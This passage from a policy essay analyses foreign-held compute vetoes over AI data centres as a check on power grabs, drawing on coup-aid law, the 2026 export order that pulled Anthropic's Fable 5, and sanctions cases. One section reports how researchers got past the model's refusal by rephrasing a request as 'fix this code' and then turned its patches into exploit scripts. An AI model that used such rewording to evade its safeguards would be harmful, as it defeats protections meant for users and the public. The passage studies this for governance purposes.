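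Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018) found in *Even Generals Need Friends* that foreign reactions strongly influence how long a coup leader lasts, especially when they come from powerful actors. So the doubt is mostly about whether a friendly power would react strongly at all.

### Greece in 1967

On April 21, 1967, a group of colonels seized power in Greece, a NATO ally that hosted American nuclear weapons. They lobbied Washington intensely for quick recognition, as Goemans and Marinov note, so the United States had some leverage over them.

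The United States held back heavy weapons such as tanks and aircraft from Greece but kept supplying lighter equipment. It released some of the heavy weapons in October 1968, two months after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and lifted the rest of the ban in September 1970, although the junta still hadn't held a parliamentary election. The European Economic Community, which had no bases in Greece to lose, froze its association agreement with the country until the junta fell in 1974.

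American resolve weakened when the Soviet threat made Greece more useful. A president with some choice over his timing could learn from this and act when his allies need him most.

### The American law on coups

The United States has had a law meant to prevent this sort of drift since 1984, when Congress passed a version for El Salvador. Congress extended it to all countries the following year. The current version, Section 7008 of the annual foreign aid law, bars most aid to a government if the military has deposed a "duly elected" leader or played a decisive role in doing so. Aid can resume once the secretary of state certifies that a democratically elected government has taken office. *H.R. 8595*, the House spending bill for fiscal 2027, keeps the ban.

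The rule has large gaps, which the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) sets out. The rule exempts humanitarian aid and several other kinds. Since fiscal 2023 the secretary has been able to waive it for national security, and first did so in 2024 to help Gabon's maritime forces. Most importantly, the law doesn't define "duly elected" or set a deadline for deciding whether a coup has happened.

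Officials often avoid saying "coup", but Lawfare points out that the word itself has no legal effect. Aid has to stop once policymakers, advised by lawyers, conclude that the facts fit the law, so the simplest way to continue aid is to avoid deciding whether they do.

Officials have sometimes given ingenious reasons for not applying the law. In 2009, soldiers arrested the president of Honduras and flew him out of the country. The State Department called this a coup but not a "military coup", partly because the Honduran legislature and courts had endorsed it. When Niger's army removed its president in 2010, the department noted that he had extended his own rule, which suggested he was no longer duly elected. It called the fall of Burkina Faso's president in 2014 a "popular uprising". Washington suspended aid to Honduras and Niger anyway, but remained free to restart some programmes when it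 chose.

The law wouldn't apply to the president in the opening scene, because nobody has deposed him. The Congressional Research Service asks whether Congress should extend it to civilian leaders who get around term limits.

### Egypt in 2013

Egypt's army removed Mohamed Morsi, the elected president, on July 3, 2013. Egypt had been at peace with Israel since 1979 and received about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. The State Department never decided whether a coup had taken place.

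The Obama administration did suspend some aid in October, two months after security forces killed more than 800 people while clearing a protest camp in Cairo. It withheld F-16 jets, Apache helicopters, Harpoon missiles, tank kits and $260 million in cash. The Apaches arrived in late 2014, and Obama released the other weapons in March 2015. By then Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who had led the takeover, was president. From fiscal 2014, Congress also let aid to Egypt continue, with conditions, despite the coup law.

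Tougher measures might not have changed the outcome. *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups* raises the possibility that foreign signals make no difference to what follows a coup in strategically important states like Egypt. But US officials spent so long looking for a way to avoid the question that it is hard to imagine them shutting down Egypt's government computers.

### Niger in 2023 and 2024

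Niger was an important military partner of the United States, which had more than a thousand troops and three drone bases there and used them against groups linked to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. On July 26, 2023, soldiers confined President Mohamed Bazoum to his palace and declared that they had removed him from office.

Secretary of State Antony Blinken condemned the seizure of power that day without calling it a coup. In early August he paused some aid, worth nearly $200 million according to a statement carried by allAfrica, and the Pentagon suspended military cooperation. But the United States didn't formally find that a coup had taken place until October 10, 76 days after the takeover. It had delayed the finding to encourage the soldiers to back down, according to *The United States Designates the Overthrow of Niger’s Government a “Coup d’Etat”* (2024), an article in the *American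 Journal of International Law*. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. declares ouster of Niger’s president a coup, suspends military aid* (2023) said it had become clear that the junta wouldn't follow the constitution and meant to replace it.

Washington had a reason to wait, because it could use the threat of a finding as leverage only once. But Bazoum stayed locked up, and on March 17, 2024, the junta ordered the American troops out. The last of them left that September. The delay didn't save the bases, though Washington might have lost them sooner if it had made the finding earlier.

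Washington has since moved closer to the region's juntas. *Washington intensifie son rapprochement avec le Mali, le Niger et le Burkina* (Senecal, 2026) describes an effort to counter Russian influence that puts security and economic interests first. *US Africa Command Chief Offers Mali Help* (Diarra, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the head of US Africa Command told Assimi Goïta, who took power in Mali through two coups, that the United States was ready to help him fight terrorism. The coup law still applied to Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso in September 2025, so a written ban can restrict aid for years without preventing closer relations with a government.

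### When the ruler is already in office

Kais Saied won Tunisia's presidency in a free election in 2019. On July 25, 2021, he dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament, citing an emergency clause in the constitution. An army vehicle blocked the parliament's gates while crowds celebrated elsewhere in the capital. In September he gave himself the power to rule by decree, and in March 2022 he dissolved parliament.

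The United States never formally determined that a coup had taken place in Tunisia, but it paused a planned development grant of almost $500 million, and the following spring the Biden administration proposed cutting aid by nearly half. The European Union wanted Tunisia's help with migration, and in July 2023 it signed a deal that included €105 million for border control. The African Union suspended Niger within a month of its coup but never suspended Tunisia.

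This difference fits a wider pattern. In *Patterns of African Union Sanctions on Coups d'État*, Hosoi (2025) found that since 2007 the African Union has rarely imposed sanctions after coups that weren't purely military. A foreign veto is meant largely for use against rulers who already hold office, and other governments seem most willing to tolerate those rulers.

A ruler might also pose as the victim of a coup. PBS reported that in November 2025, three days after an election in Guinea-Bissau, soldiers announced that they had taken power, and the president told French media that they had deposed and arrested him. But Dersso and Shewadeg (2025), in *Coup d’état continues to surge as the African Union and regional bodies*, write that he had orchestrated the coup to avoid losing the election. If they are right, a keyholder who rushed to defend the elected president would have helped the person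 who planned the coup.

### Why doubt favours doing nothing

In a disputed takeover, a keyholder may not know who the lawful government is. DGAP's *Stabilization Policies After the Sahel Coups* (2024) found that donors judge the legitimacy of coup governments very differently, with no clear criteria or reliable data. Waiting is safer for the keyholder's career, because if she turns out to be wrong she can say that nobody knew enough at the time, whereas stopping the chips by mistake would shut down an innocent ally's hospitals.

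A court ruling can give foreign keyholders a respectable reason to wait. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president replaces officials with AI systems that put his orders first, and judges under pressure from him allow it. A foreign ministry would find it hard to argue that it understood the host's constitution better than the host's own judges. But outsiders don't always defer to such rulings. When Madagascar's top court ratified a military takeover in October 2025, the African Union suspended the country anyway, according to the American Foreign Policy Council.

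Outsiders also tend to give a new ruler the benefit of the doubt once he promises to behave well. The European Union condemned Mali's August 2020 coup but then supported an agreed transition and restarted its two security missions there. It imposed sanctions only after a second coup nine months later, as European Democracy Hub's *Crafting an EU strategy for coups* recounts.

Allies may also wait for one another. Suppose any one of the eight foreign founders in MacAskill's plan could stop a rogue American president, and all would gain if somebody did. Whoever acts suffers a loss equal to 30 percent of that gain, through lost trade or a damaged alliance. A sole keyholder would act because she would still gain overall, but with eight keyholders, each would prefer to let someone else act and take the blame.

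The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma. If all eight keyholders hold back with the same probability, they are in equilibrium when each does equally well by acting or waiting. That requires a 30 percent chance that none of the other seven acts, so each holds back with a probability of 0.3^(1/7), or about 84 percent. With these invented figures, the chance that nobody acts rises from zero with one keyholder to about 25 percent with eight, even though all eight want the president stopped.

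Powell and Ben Hammou argue in *The International Community, Coups, and Electoral ‘Attaboys’* that would-be coup leaders study how foreigners responded to the last coup, and that a weak response may embolden them.

### Would a lapsing licence help?

American coup law lets aid continue until somebody decides that a coup has happened, whereas an operating licence lapses unless somebody renews it. Weekly licences would have come up for renewal ten or eleven times in the 76 days between Niger's coup and Washington's finding that a coup had occurred, so officials could not have kept the junta's machines running by putting off the decision.

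Because the licences lapse, allies can also stop the chips just by waiting for one another. If a licence needs six signatures out of nine, four undecided members are enough to let it expire.

But the keyholder can always sign, and US military aid to Egypt gives a good idea of how often that might happen. Congress placed human rights conditions on $320 million of Egypt's yearly military aid, which must be met or waived before the State Department can release the money. In October 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio waived them, citing Egypt's "helpful role" in the war with Iran. The Biden administration had done the same in 2024, citing Egypt's help in efforts to end the war in Gaza. According to *Rubio waives human rights restrictions to release $320 million in military aid* (Price and Lee, 2026), such waivers have become routine under both parties.

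The conditions have had some effect. In January 2022, Biden's officials withheld $130 million from Egypt, although they approved about $2.5 billion in arms sales to it the same week. A lapsing licence would probably work similarly. It would overcome hesitation, which matters a good deal in the first week of a crisis, but it would do little to sway a keyholder who had decided that the president was too useful to lose.

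Repetition would also weaken the veto. After the judge has signed a hundred renewals, the president's ambassador need only ask her to sign again, as she did last week, and refusing will look like the hostile act. By then, her office might well have handed the job to a clerk.

### Deciding the rules in advance

A treaty could improve on the American law by naming events that anyone can check. The licence might end, for instance, if the certified winner of an election hasn't taken office by the date in the constitution, or if parliament has been unable to meet for 60 days. The parliamentary rule would have stopped Tunisia's chips on September 23, 2021, the day after Saied announced that he would rule by decree. A written rule also partly protects the keyholder, because she can tell an angry ally that the treaty left her no choice.

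Such rules would sometimes punish the wrong government. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, stayed in office after his five-year term was due to end in May 2024 because Ukrainian law forbids elections under martial law. A rule that stopped the chips whenever a president outstayed his term would have disabled Ukraine's AI compute during Russia's invasion. An exception for emergencies would fix that, but Saied could have invoked it too, since he also claimed to be acting in an emergency. A careful autocrat could also stay within the rules by keeping parliament meeting and holding every election on time while his courts disqualified the opposition.

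It therefore matters who judges the exceptions. Under the coup law, the government that makes the finding may lose its bases if it finds that a coup took place. The Congressional Research Service asks whether Congress should set a deadline for findings or involve independent third parties in them. Both seem sensible for a compute veto, though the deadline would be much easier to write.

### Judges and other independent keyholders

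A court has no drone base to protect, and at least one foreign court has ruled against a junta that governments were still trying to win over. On December 15, 2023, 142 days after the coup, the court of the West African bloc ECOWAS ordered Niger to free Bazoum and restore him to office. The junta ignored the order. If the court had held a key, it could have enforced its ruling without the junta's cooperation, but only months after the coup.

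Courts are slow for good reasons, since they hear both sides and require evidence. They might work better if the chips stopped first under a written rule and the host had to ask the court to restart them. The delay would hurt the ruler rather than his opponents, although an innocent government would suffer the same delay after a false alarm.

A private person, such as the retired judge, could decide faster and has no arms contracts to protect. But she has no intelligence service and would depend on what governments chose to tell her. Nobody has tested whether such a person would refuse a head of state who was threatening her by name.

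### Keyholders who want different things

Governments with different interests reacted to Niger's coup at different speeds. The European Union immediately cut off aid, and ECOWAS imposed sanctions and threatened force within four days, while Washington took 76 days to formally find that a coup had occurred. Morocco, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates built pragmatic relations with new military rulers, according to *Understanding Africa’s Coups*.

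A diverse group of keyholders is more likely to include strict members, but also lenient ones, and a host state that needs only a few signatures will go to the lenient ones. Choosing keyholders with varied interests therefore helps little unless a small minority can block approval.

Even strict keyholders can back down. In January 2024, Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso announced that they were leaving ECOWAS. ECOWAS then reopened talks and lifted most of its sanctions on Niger, apparently because it feared breaking up. A compute scheme would be open to the same pressure if its members cared more about keeping the host in than about enforcing the rules.

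### Would a coalition of democracies act?

In Forethought's plan for a shared AGI project, MacAskill gives two reasons why a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy. First, each country will demand checks because it fears the others could disempower it. Second, few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the typical leader in a group is much less likely to want to be one than a single leader picked at random.

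Simple arithmetic strongly supports the second reason. Suppose, for illustration, that each of nine leaders independently has a 10 percent chance of wanting to rule as a dictator. The chance that at least five do is about 1 in 1,100. If a majority had to approve every important use of the project's AI, one bad leader would find it very hard to turn the project into a dictatorship.

But this argument is about what leaders want for themselves, while the veto depends on how they respond to a power grab in another country. Lyndon Johnson and Barack Obama did not want to become dictators, yet both maintained relations with soldiers who had overthrown an ally's government. Eight leaders who sincerely support democracy could all disapprove of a power grab in Washington and still renew the licence to protect trade or NATO.

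The fear of being disempowered is a better reason to expect keyholders to act. A coup in Niger didn't threaten anyone in Brussels or Washington, whereas an American president with sole control of AGI might threaten Canada and Japan directly. Weak responses to past coups could understate how likely the members of MacAskill's project are to act, because they would be protecting themselves. But they would also be defying the country that guarantees their security, at the moment when it was most dangerous. Britain wouldn't fear being disempowered if it held a key to Kenya's data centres, so past coups are a better guide there.

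## What if the keyholder's own government gives the orders?

The judge in the opening scene is safe from the president's police, but her own government can fine her, freeze her bank account, take her passport or imprison her. Moving the key abroad takes it away from the host government but puts it within reach of another, which the host's citizens didn't elect.

Her ministers could misuse that power in two ways. They could order her to let the licence lapse when the president has done nothing wrong, perhaps to win a dispute over fishing rights. Or they could order her to keep signing while he cancels an election, because he lets their navy use his ports. In either case, her courage and judgment would matter much less than the scheme's designers had hoped.

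The evidence about orders to stop is much better. In the clearest case, in June 2026, the US government made an American company withdraw its two newest AI models worldwide in one evening.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

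On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" they didn't describe, but Anthropic left them up.

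At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Lutnick gave no reason and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everybody, including Americans in the United States, whom the order didn't cover. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

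Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company called the reported flaw narrow and said that recalling a model over it would, as a general standard, halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had a lot to lose by defying the order, because it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, with a valuation above $900 billion.

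### Two accounts of the flaw

The government's account comes mostly from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In this account, the government issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

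Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She said the researchers gave Fable 5 some code with known weaknesses, and it refused to "review the code for security issues". When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it wrote patches, which they then manually turned into scripts, according to Fortune's *Fix this code* (2026). Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses. One part of Amazon's report also demonstrated an attack, but every model Anthropic tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

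Anthropic's account of how serious the flaw was is more convincing than the government's, because it describes a test that other people could repeat, while the government published no evidence. But Anthropic chose the tests and had an incentive to make the flaw look small, and officials may have known things they couldn't publish. A keyholder who received such an order on a Friday afternoon would have had no time to find out which side was right.

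### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. It takes effect at once, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

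Neither fits well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered all foreigners. It is also doubtful that anyone had exported anything. When a person in Toronto uses Fable 5, they send a question and get an answer, while the model weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. The Commerce Department had itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

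The government's best reply is probably that access can leak some of the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak. It points out that the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, the form of a program that computers execute, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from it.

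Rozenshtein still thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. No court ever ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Four members of the House, two from each party, had already sent Lutnick 12 questions about his evidence and his authority. They asked, among other things, who in the administration would decide whether access could be restored (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

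### What it took to lift the order

On June 26 Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after losing it.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also stopped more harmless coding requests than before. Lutnick's terms went beyond this fix, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the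 company broke its commitments.

The government therefore gained a lasting say over the company's releases, which it did not have on June 11. The Center for American Progress describes the result as an emerging system of de facto licensing. A government that can order a keyholder to stop a country's chips could bargain in the same way over when to let them restart, and the host country would bear the consequences.

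### What carries over to chips

The order cut off access to two models but did not stop any chips in other countries, although Rozenshtein calls its effect a "global kill switch". A data centre in Frankfurt could keep running any model whose weights it held, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The order was also an exporter's control, which the United States imposed for its own security, and no host state had agreed to it as a safeguard.

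The relationship between a government and a company on its territory does carry over. A keyholder in the United States could receive the same kind of private letter, with the same penalties. She might obey it even if she thought it mistaken, and the dispute could end before a judge reviewed it. The order would also affect people it wasn't aimed at, as happened when Anthropic couldn't separate Americans from foreigners. A keyholder who licenses a whole data centre can't withhold the licence from the secret police who use it without also withholding it from the hospitals.

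The legal case against the judge might even be stronger than it was against Anthropic, because renewing an operating licence does send a signed file across the border. In December 2024 the Commerce Department clarified that export controls apply to software keys that give access to hardware or renew permission to use it. The clarification was part of a package of rules about chips and chipmaking equipment for China, but it comes close to describing the licence in Petrie's design.

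### An email account

On February 6, 2025, President Trump signed an order authorising sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a war crimes court in The Hague that had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The ICC's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was sanctioned, and by May he had lost his Microsoft email account.

Court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled the chief prosecutor's email account, according to PBS's *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended its services to the court, as heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports. Both statements can be true, since Microsoft could have cancelled one account while still serving the court as a whole. A Microsoft witness later told British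 MPs that the court, not the company, had made the decision. Microsoft then apologised for an inaccuracy and asked Parliament to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. It still maintains that the court decides its users' access, and that the company was in contact with the court throughout the disconnection. It remains unclear who turned off the account.

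The pressure came from Washington. Khan seems to have lost the account permanently, since he moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. He could appeal to Microsoft or his own employer, but neither could lift the sanctions.

On October 9, 2026, the United States sanctioned the entire International Criminal Court. The Treasury allowed transactions needed to keep the court operating for another 180 days, until early April 2027. The State Department said this would give the court's member countries time to make progress on American concerns, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026) shows that a separate Treasury licence covers telecommunications and business software. However, Quell's *‘Piece by piece’* (2026) lists technology companies among those that the sanctions cut off from the court.

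The 180-day permission works much like an operating licence, and the US government has announced what it wants before the permission expires. Expiry works just as well as a negotiating deadline as it does as a check on rulers, which is the purpose the designers of compute vetoes have in mind.

### A refinery

The Russian state company Rosneft owns about 49 percent of Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery in western India. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025. Four days later Microsoft, an American company, suspended Nayara's email and other services, although neither the United States nor India had imposed those sanctions.

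Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had acted on its own, without notice, and that no American or Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft had restored the services by July 30, after about eight days, and said it was in talks with the EU about keeping them running. So the company made the decision to suspend them under pressure from a third government. It is hard to tell whether it restored them because of the lawsuit, the talks or the bad publicity.

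Nayara could usefully sue Microsoft in India, because Microsoft does a lot of business there and would be reluctant to ignore an Indian court. If the keyholder were a retired judge with no property in the host state, he or she could easily ignore that state's courts.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has relied heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. That September, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, then corrected himself to say there had been none. Musk said he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war, and that American sanctions barred service in Crimea without the US government's approval.

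Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported in 2025 that Musk had gone further that same month and ordered a cut in coverage around Kherson during a Ukrainian counteroffensive because he feared Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, Musk cut off Ukrainian troops' communications during a battle based on his own judgment of the risk of nuclear war. It isn't clear how long the outage lasted.

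In both episodes, Ukraine could only plead with Musk or Washington. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which shifted some of Ukraine's dependence from Musk to the American government. In February 2025, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a deal on its minerals. Musk said this was false. Such a threat, if anyone made it, is what a host state should fear most from a keyholder's government, because it had nothing to do with how Ukraine was using the service.

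### Orders to keep signing

A government that wanted to protect a favoured president would more often need to forbid a keyholder to refuse. Nobody has yet given a keyholder that order, but Anthropic has faced related pressure. The Pentagon wanted contract terms allowing it to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic declined, citing mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Within about four months, the government had punished Anthropic for refusing to allow some uses and then made it stop others. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

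In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to help the FBI get into the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers, who had killed 14 people. The phone would accept only software that Apple had signed, so the FBI needed Apple to write and sign a special version. Apple refused and challenged the order in court. The government withdrew in March, after somebody else had found a way into the phone, which left open whether it could force a company to sign software.

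The type of lock determines which order is easier for the keyholder's government to give. With an operating licence, the government can stop the chips by telling the judge not to sign, but to keep them running it has to make her sign or seize her key. With a kill switch, it can protect a friendly president by telling her to leave the switch alone, but to shut down an unfriendly president's chips it has to make her act. Courts are generally more reluctant to force people to act than to forbid them from acting, so a licence offers somewhat more protection against a government that favours the host, and a kill switch offers somewhat more against one that is hostile to it.

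### Keys in three countries

The usual answer is to spread the keys over several jurisdictions, so that no single government can give the decisive order. As an example with invented figures, suppose three keyholders live in three unrelated countries. In any year, each government has a 10 percent chance of wrongly ordering its keyholder to refuse to sign. If the host's president attempts a power grab, each government has a 40 percent chance of ordering its keyholder to keep signing. The governments decide independently, the keyholders obey, and a keyholder with no orders does the right thing.

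| Signatures the licence needs | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance that the chips keep running in a power grab |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a sole keyholder | 10% | 40% |
| One, from any of the three | 0.1% | 78% |
| Two of the three | 2.8% | 35% |
| All three | 27% | 6% |

Spreading the keys across three countries protects the host from one kind of government order, to withhold a signature or to give one, but exposes it to more of the other. If any one signature is enough, a hostile government can't stop the chips alone, but a host president who wants to keep them running needs the help of only one of the three governments. If all three must sign, he needs the help of all three, but any one of them can shut down his country's chips over an unrelated dispute, such as one about fishing rights.

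A two-out-of-three rule beats a sole keyholder in both columns, but its advantage in the last column depends on the assumption that each government has a 40 percent chance of protecting the president. If each government is more likely than not to protect the president, a majority rule does worse than a sole keyholder. At 60 percent, the chips would keep running in 65 percent of power grabs with three keyholders, compared with 60 percent with one. A 60 percent chance of protection doesn't seem high for a host as useful to the United States as Egypt has been.

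The countries also have to be independent of each other in practice. The ICC sits in the Netherlands, its prosecutor is British and its president is Japanese, yet American sanctions reached all of them. PBS reported that Khan's bank accounts in Britain were blocked, although Britain belongs to the court. A government with enough power over banks and software can pressure a keyholder outside its jurisdiction. If one government could give effective orders to all three keyholders, the two extra keys would add no protection against it. Keyholders in Switzerland, Brazil and Japan may be less independent than they look, because their banks all need dollars.

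### Which protections have faced a real test?

International organisations usually have legal immunity, so their host country may not search their offices, seize their files or prosecute their staff for official acts. The ICC has this protection in the Netherlands, but ICANN, which looks after the internet's root key from California, does not. A body that held compute keys could also have immunity, which would give it good grounds to refuse local police or court orders. But immunity depends on the country that grants it, and in the United States the president may withdraw an organisation's immunity by executive order.

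The sanctions on the ICC have severely tested its immunity, which has protected the court less than its founders must have hoped. Without entering the court's building, Washington forbade Americans to deal with people who work there, and immunity doesn't stop a bank from closing their accounts. *US sanctions* (Anderson 2026) discusses the court's need to stop relying on American technology. A new keyholding body would do well to start with non-American email, banking and cloud services, though it couldn't easily avoid American chips.

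Another proposal is to give the keys to individuals instead of firms. A government can threaten a firm's shareholders, foreign staff and government contracts. A retired judge has none of these and can refuse on principle. But the United States has also sanctioned more than a dozen individuals over the ICC, including the court's president, Tomoko Akane. The court vowed to carry on, and three of its judges are suing the US government, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. However, six senior officials had left by May 2025 because they were worried about sanctions. It would be very hard to tell in advance whether a keyholder would hold out or give in to financial pressure.

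Firms are not always the weaker choice, either. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees in September 2025 that Microsoft had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The company had reviewed allegations in *The Guardian* that the unit was using its cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. It acted 50 days after the article appeared, although Israel is one of Washington's closest partners. One person would find it harder to take on a defence ministry than a large firm would, because the firm has lawyers, money and other customers to think of.

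Public logs would record every renewal and refusal. The June order gives some idea of what publicity can do. Anthropic announced it the same evening, Bloomberg had published the letter by June 16, and two days later members of Congress were asking detailed questions. Even so, the public waited until July 1 for Fable 5. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the government normally keeps such letters private, so publicity depended on the company's willingness to speak.

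A log is less useful when a government orders the keyholder to keep signing, because a signature given under duress looks like any other. Some internet companies regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret orders, so its disappearance serves as a warning. A keyholder could include a similar statement with each signature, but the warning would fail if her government also ordered her to keep making the statement.

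Finally, a company can promise to fight such orders in court. In April 2025, Microsoft promised European governments that it would do so if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. No government is known to have issued Microsoft such an order, so the promise is untested. Anthropic's behaviour is a reason for caution. It was already fighting the Pentagon's designation in court when the June order arrived, but it still complied within hours.

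A court challenge also protects only against an order to sign, not against an order to withhold a signature. Apple could refuse to sign while the lawyers argued, and the phone stayed locked. Anthropic's models stayed off while Legion's lawyers argued. Similarly, if the judge's government orders her to sign and she challenges the order, the licence lapses during the case and the president's chips stop. But the licence also lapses if she challenges an order not to sign. To keep an innocent country's machines running, she would need a court to suspend the order before the current licence ran out. In Petrie's example, that leaves just under a week.

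## Can a foreign kill switch be used more than once?

Suppose the judge in the opening scene lets the licence lapse, the president's machines stop, and the army sides with the winner of the election. The veto has worked, but every government with a similar lock on its data centres now knows that a foreigner will use it, and some start looking for chips that nobody abroad can stop. When another president tries the same thing a few years later, he uses machines without a lock.

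The argument that a kill switch works only once also applies to a lapsing licence. If that argument is right, the veto is weaker even before its first use, because a keyholder who expects only one chance will be tempted to save it for a worse crisis.

### Losing one host or losing them all

The judge may lose her leverage over the host she stopped, depending largely on whether its president stays in power. If he does, he will remove the lock as soon as he can, but if he loses power, his successor will owe her a good deal and may well keep it.

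A foreign leader who uses a kill switch may also lose the trust of all the other host states, which would be far more serious. The first use of a secret switch reveals that it exists. Hosts that agreed to a veto already know about it, but they learn that she will use it, and for what. A ruler planning a power grab then has a new reason to replace his chips early. An honest government might be reassured if she acted against a man who had plainly lost an election, but horrified if she acted in a dispute over fishing rights.

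### How sure would the keyholder have to be?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that preventing a power grab is worth 100 to the judge, and that stopping the compute would prevent it half the time. If she acts, she loses 10 through the host's retaliation and 25 in future leverage, whether or not she was right. If p is the probability that this really is a power grab, she expects to gain 0.5 × 100 × p, or 50p, and to lose 35. She therefore acts only when she is at least 70 percent sure.

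If using the key didn't reduce her leverage, she would need to be only 20 percent sure, so most of her caution comes from the fear that she couldn't use it again. The model also leaves out harm to the people who depend on the chips. If stopping an innocent government's chips did a further 20 units of harm, she would have to be about 79 percent sure.

A patient ruler can exploit this by moving in small steps while he puts loyal people in charge of the army and the courts. As he does, the judge grows more certain, but stopping the chips becomes less likely to change anything.

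| What the president has just done | How sure she is that it is a power grab | Chance that a stop changes the outcome | Expected gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponed local elections after a flood | 30% | 50% | 15 |
| Replaced the electoral commission | 50% | 45% | 22.5 |
| Arrested opposition leaders for fraud | 75% | 40% | 30 |
| Cancelled the national election | 100% | 30% | 30 |

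The gain never reaches 35, so she never acts. By the time of the arrests she is more than 70 percent sure, but a stop is less likely to work, so she would need to be 87.5 percent sure to act. When he cancels the election she is certain, but it is too late. She does even worse if she treats each step as a separate offence worth, say, 25, because stopping any one would gain her at most 12.5.

But holding back also reduces her leverage. Once everyone can see that the president has made himself a dictator and that the judge went on signing, other rulers will conclude that they can ignore her. Suppose she loses 15 of the 25 she was trying to protect. Acting is then better when 50p − 35 is greater than −15p, which is true once she is about 54 percent sure. A keyholder who understands this should act sooner, but only if she expects to still be in the job when other rulers start to ignore her.

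The figure of 25 matters more than any other number in the model, but nobody has measured it for compute. The most comparable long record comes from finance.

### Weaponised interdependence

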